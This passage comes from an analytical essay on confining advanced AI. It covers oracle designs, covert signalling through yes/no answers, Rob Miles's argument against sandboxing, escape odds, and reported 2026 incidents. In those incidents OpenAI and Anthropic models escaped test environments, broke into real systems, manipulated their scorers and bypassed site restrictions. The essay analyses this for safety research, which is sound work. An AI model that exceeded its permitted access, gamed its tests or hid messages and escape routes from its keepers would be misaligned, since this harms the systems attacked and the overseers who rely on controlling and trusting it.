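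People can ask this oracle for as much detail as they like, if an automatic system can score the answer when nobody reads it. To ask whether a medical treatment works, they must be prepared to test it whenever the system hides the answer. They also can't put the same question to a second oracle after the first one's answer is hidden, because the first might then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. The oracle learns only from the hidden cases, so making them rare slows its training.

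An AI that predicts what would happen if nobody heard its prediction is well suited to giving warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prove false because someone acted on them. A city, for example, needs to know about the flood that would come if nobody heard the forecast, so that it can act to prevent it.

Asking an oracle what would happen if nobody read its answer works less well when the answer depends on what the reader comes to believe. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that someone who has read the answer is no longer in the world it describes. Yet asking for an answer that stays true once people know it brings back the danger that the oracle will steer events through what it says. Heitzig imagines a founder who asks how likely her startup is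 to succeed, when her investors will also read the answer. Either 10% or 90% would become correct if the oracle announced it, so an oracle that picks one is choosing the company's future. Heitzig would instead have the oracle report a set of probabilities fixed by a rule laid down in advance, so that it doesn't choose which answer to give.

An oracle that isn't trying to manipulate anyone can also pass on manipulation by something else. This problem emerged from Armstrong's 2019 post *Contest*, which offered $1,000 for good questions to put to oracles. One entrant proposed asking the counterfactual oracle to predict the most useful message its keepers would send back to themselves after a week in which it had stayed silent, but he then saw a flaw. If a dangerous AI arose during that week, it could write the message, and an honest oracle would deliver it. Shorter forecasts reduce this risk.

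### An oracle that picks from a list

The other design in Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper is the low-bandwidth oracle, which has to choose from a short list of answers that its keepers believe are safe. People do read the answer, and the reward depends on what happens afterwards. The keepers also try to make the oracle pursue only its reward for the current question, so that it has no reason to spread a plan over many questions.

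This oracle can answer questions that nobody knows how to score automatically. For example, its keepers can give it a list of research projects and ask which one to fund. They then fund its choice and another project picked at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better they judge its choice to have done. Their judgment can be entirely subjective. Questions are best when knowing the answer doesn't change which answer is best, and worst when naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely, as when investors rush to buy whichever share the oracle picks.

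Armstrong admits in *Contest* that under both designs the keepers can no longer ask whatever they like or clear up a misunderstanding in a long discussion. They also cannot safely get around the short list by adding oracles. Suppose that any 5-bit message is safe, and the keepers want to choose among 1,024 options, which takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. Each half could be harmless but the full answer dangerous, unless the keepers can check and reward the first half before they consult the second oracle.

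### Whether "yes" or "no" can steer events

Even an oracle that can only say "yes" or "no" might get a dangerous message out, one answer at a time. In the simplest case, a cooperative user asks whether the first bit of a program is 1, then the second, and so on until the program is complete. Keepers can prevent this by controlling who asks the questions. Häggström (2018), in *Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button*, considers a harder case, in which the AI must smuggle the message past its keepers, who reset it after every answer. He concludes that this may be possible in principle, but that whether it would work in practice is unclear and depends on how well the AI can conceal its dishonest answers.

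Having to conceal a message greatly reduces how much information the AI can send. The figure of 158 bits for a hundred three-way answers assumes that the AI can answer however it likes. Suppose instead that each question has one correct answer and that the AI can risk at most one lie. It can answer every question correctly, or give either of two wrong answers to any one of the 100 questions. A choice among these 201 possible patterns carries less than 8 bits. Good checking can therefore remove most of the channel's capacity, and somebody would still have to notice the message and act on it.

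But the AI may not need to send a message to do harm. If health officials ask whether a new vaccine is safe enough to give to everyone, a false "yes" could kill many people, even though the answer is only one bit. Limiting the length of answers doesn't limit how much depends on them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats even a question-answering oracle as able to act on the world indirectly, which would be concerning if the oracle had goals for the world.

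The objection therefore shows that short answers are not safe just because they are short. It is much weaker against an oracle asked whether a number is prime, since people can check the answer before acting on it. To steer events, the AI has to predict what people will do with each answer, prefer one outcome to another and avoid detection until it is too late. Its keepers can make detection more likely by asking only questions whose answers they can check, but that rules out many of the questions they would want a superintelligence to answer. Rewarding each answer separately removes the AI's preference between outcomes, but only if the AI cares about nothing except that reward.

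Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to keep the preference from forming. They contrast this with earlier work on oracles, including the 2012 paper, which was about containing a superintelligence once it existed. They would train a system to estimate how probable statements are, and never reward it for the effects of its predictions. To keep it from picking up human drives from its training text, they would label most of that text as things people have claimed, so that the system treats a stated goal as evidence about the speaker. They prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that causes serious harm through hidden goals of its own. The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes or people using accurate predictions to do harm. They also list requirements for the labelling step but don't yet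 have an algorithm for it.

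## Rob Miles's case against relying on a box, and how AI is confined in practice

Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, thinks people should build an AI that doesn't want to do harm instead of relying on a box to stop one that does. He explained why in *AI? Just Sandbox it...*, a video for the computer science channel Computerphile that the episode guide TheTVDB dates to 23 June 2017. He was answering viewers who thought they had a simple fix for dangerous AI. A sandbox is a box made mostly of software, used to run untrusted programs in isolation.

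In VoiceTube's transcript of the video, Miles argues that containing an AI means outwitting it, and nobody can count on outwitting a superintelligence. The AI also "only has to get out once". If the builders do make a box that lets nothing out, the AI is useless to them. To get any use from it, they must let it propose actions and have a gatekeeper approve or reject each one. But they don't know whether its goals match theirs, and if it is cleverer than they are, they can't reliably tell its good proposals from its harmful ones. It might also have a long-term plan whose individual steps all look harmless. Miles sees this as an example of a trade-off with any tool, since one way to make a powerful tool less dangerous is to make it less powerful or less flexible.

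Unlike Yudkowsky's argument, this one doesn't depend on persuasion. The Gatekeeper in Yudkowsky's game could win by refusing everything, but in Miles's example, refusing everything makes the AI as useless as a rock. And a gatekeeper who can't be persuaded might still approve a plan they don't understand.

### Outwitting the AI

Whether a concrete wall holds depends on physics, not on outwitting the AI, which is why Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom preferred "dumb" barriers. But the builders need to know which barriers to build. *Why can't we just "put the AI in a box"*, a short introductory answer, suggests that an AI might learn to send radio signals with its own hardware. Metal shielding is a dumb barrier against that, but builders will install it only if they have thought of the problem. Miles's claim is therefore too strong for physical isolation, where the AI has to find something that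 its builders missed.

Software barriers fit his description better. People write every sandbox, and any mistake they make is a possible way out for an AI clever enough to find it. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing had left an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual refusals to hack so that it could measure how well they did it. The environment had a restricted network connection. Joshua Saxe, who co-founded a security start-up, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, that OpenAI should probably have cut it off from the rest of the world altogether. The incident supports Miles's point about software, but it is not evidence that an AI could escape from a computer with no network connection.

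### Getting out once

An AI may need only one successful escape, but its keepers may need to catch only one failed attempt. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the keepers catch a failed attempt with probability d and then shut the AI down for good. If the AI keeps trying until it either escapes or is shut down, its chance of escaping is

p / (p + (1 − p)d).

If each escape attempt has a 1% chance of working and the keepers never detect the failures, the AI eventually escapes. If they catch half of its failures, its chance of ever escaping falls to about 2%. A superintelligence would probably do better, because it could wait for an attempt likely to work.

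The calculation also assumes that the keepers act on what they find. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* that OpenAI's staff had noticed signs of agents breaking out of test environments as early as May, about two months before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI later deactivated one of the models responsible, a research prototype. But developers keep training stronger models, and each has its own chances to escape.

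Miles's point is strongest if nobody can undo an escape. Hugging Face detected the intruding agents and stopped them. Stopping an escaped superintelligence might be impossible, but that would be because of its abilities once it was out, which the builders of a box can't infer from its escape.

### What a contained AI is good for

The comparison with a rock is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's point about computers buried in concrete. The rock comparison is weakest for problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, and mathematical proofs are the clearest example. People can write a conjecture in a formal language and ask the boxed AI to prove it. A small program called a proof checker then tests every step against fixed rules of logic. If the checker accepts the proof, the conjecture follows from the axioms, whatever the AI's goals and however it found the proof. The keepers can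 delete the proof without reading it and keep only the checker's verdict, which is a single bit and can't contain a plea or a hidden message.

This arrangement requires a checker with no mistakes the AI could exploit and a formal statement that means what people think it means. If an AI proves that a program meets its specification, the proof doesn't protect against a danger the specification left out. Answers to most other questions, such as requests for an oracle's long-range forecasts, can't be checked this way.

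A dangerous AI in a box can also be worth studying, unlike Miles's rock. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment that deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks, which were useful mainly because a model could cheat on them. Anthropic then tested the model in a simulated world, where another AI made up the result of everything the model did. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated companies. Several of Anthropic's released models misbehaved less in the same simulations. Anthropic learned, without putting any real company at risk, that rewarding a model for cheating can make it willing to do serious harm to complete a task. However, as Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom warned, a superintelligence might recognize that it is in a simulation.

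Miles's question about the gatekeeper ("How the hell are we supposed to know?") is hard to settle when nobody can check the answer. After the Hugging Face break-in, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study dangerous behaviour in AI, spent six days at OpenAI working out what had happened. They had more than 70,000 messages exchanged by thousands of agents, along with 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning. They relied heavily on AI, including an agent that had taken part in the hack, to read it all. Ajeya Cotra of METR told Sabin that they didn't believe this agent had deceived them but had no way to confirm it. They were also reconstructing past events, whereas a gatekeeper has to judge a plan before anyone carries it out.

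### What safety costs

Miles is right that making an AI safer usually makes it somewhat less useful, but the size of the loss varies a great deal. Confirming that a sandbox is sealed before starting a test takes little effort, while other precautions slow research or take up many people's time. OpenAI said that it had tightened its controls "at the cost of research velocity", and Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. A proof checker is unusual because it sacrifices almost no usefulness, since a mathematician who wants to know whether a conjecture is true gets the whole answer.

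Miles still calls it "sensible" to limit what a system can do, but "idiotic" to build an unsafe AI and then try to control it against its will. Shulman, who released the AI in his game with Yudkowsky, also went on supporting boxes because they seemed cheap and potentially helpful. He expected them to work better on modestly superintelligent systems than on stronger ones, and he thought the games provided a bit of evidence but didn't show that boxing was useless. The disagreement is over how much safety people should expect from a box, and whether having one will tempt them to build an AI they otherwise wouldn't.

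### Whether owners would use the box

All of this assumes that the owner wants to keep the AI in a box. Prometheus, in *Things I wish people in AI Safety would stop talking about*, argues that there is little point in discussing how an AI might talk its way out, because companies were never seriously going to box it. A boxed AI isn't useful to a company that needs customers and feedback. An agent that acts by itself is worth more than one that waits for somebody to approve each plan, and Prometheus thinks competition will force companies to build such agents to survive, even if everyone agrees that doing so is dangerous.

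The market in 2026 looks much as Prometheus predicted. More than a billion people use AI, and developers sell agents that browse the internet and run programs. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download. Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can recall it or make them run it in a box. Where a downloadable model can do much the same work as a closed one, restrictions on the closed model matter less, because people can use the downloadable one without them.

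But this is weak evidence about what a company would do with an AI it believed could kill everyone. Developers released the current models because they judged the risks acceptable, and have held some models back. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, citing its ability to find flaws in software. Two months later it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public with added safeguards. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), both OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed some releases or offered models to chosen partners first, "but neither is stopping". So far, concern about danger has led to delays and restrictions, but the companies have continued to build stronger systems.

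A company that keeps its AI boxed loses customers to a rival that doesn't, so competition is also a reason for common rules. Anthropic wants the industry to adopt a lawful and verifiable way of pacing development together, and Cotra told Sabin that the rules must be enforced "uniformly and fairly". Such rules would mean each company lost fewer customers by boxing its AI, but they would need to cover every organisation able to build such a system, because even a perfect box protects people only from the AI inside it.

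### Several layers instead of one box

Developers do confine their models in some settings, especially when they test them for dangerous skills. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. An outside tester's environment was open to the internet by mistake, so the models didn't have to break out. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the set-up of the environment, when it needed several.

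Anthropic now wants tests of hacking ability to run without internet access by default, and wants testers to check each time that the test environment is sealed off. The instructions to the model must state what it may not do, and a monitor must be able to end the test if the model goes too far. Anthropic also asks testers to have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. This partly answers Miles, since it uses the AI's own ingenuity to find mistakes that people missed. It works less well with an AI that wants to escape later, because that AI could hide the best escape route it finds.

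Extra layers help most when they fail independently, as with two Gatekeepers. Anthropic found a case where its layers hadn't failed independently. Its automated monitors had flagged some flawed training tasks, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms, and the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

In October Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and ordinary internal work. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the model had submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on sites, and that the company has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Cutting access is a move back towards the dumb barrier, in a setting where the model serves no customers.

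Companies that use AI for their daily work can't easily do the same. Anthropic puts sandboxes or automatic checks around the most autonomous agents its own staff use, and software reviews changes to its infrastructure code before they take effect. These precautions leave an agent with the access its work requires, and are meant to limit the damage it could do with that access.

Better security may not keep up with better models. OpenAI's models escaped their test environment through a software flaw that nobody had known about, so keeping the software up to date would not have stopped them. Cotra, who had just spent six days studying an escape, made the same argument as Miles in September, telling Sabin that concentrating only on securing test environments was a "losing battle" because the agents would be much more capable in six months and, with the same motives, would try their hardest to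 find holes.

### From current models to a superintelligence

If models that are not superintelligent can get through software barriers, a superintelligence very probably could too. This inference applies only to software barriers, because the models in these incidents weren't in complete physical isolation and didn't talk a human keeper into releasing them.

These models left their box to do better on a test. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity, told Stokel-Walker that OpenAI's agent had not gone rogue but had cheated at its task. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was fair for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended, though he distinguished this from a model developing malicious goals of its own. Early discussions of boxing usually imagined an AI with plans for the outside world, but builders can't assume that an AI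 with a narrow task will stay inside either.

Anthropic's incidents also complicate the idea of confining an AI in a simulated world. The company had told its models that they had no internet access, and when they reached real systems, they may have still believed these were part of the exercise. A model that thinks nothing around it is real has less reason to be careful. But the mistaken belief can't fully explain the attacks. In a follow-up, Anthropic altered the transcript of one incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, and Claude Mythos 5 still attacked them, while acknowledging that real harm was more likely.

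The accounts differ on concealment. Anthropic says Claude never tried to hide evidence of what it did and sometimes tried to stop the task. Cotra says OpenAI's agents, after finding the test answers, then studied and manipulated the system that would score them and might catch them cheating. Anthropic's finding is reassuring about the incidents it examined but weak evidence about a superintelligence, which might hide its actions so well that nobody would know there was an incident to examine.
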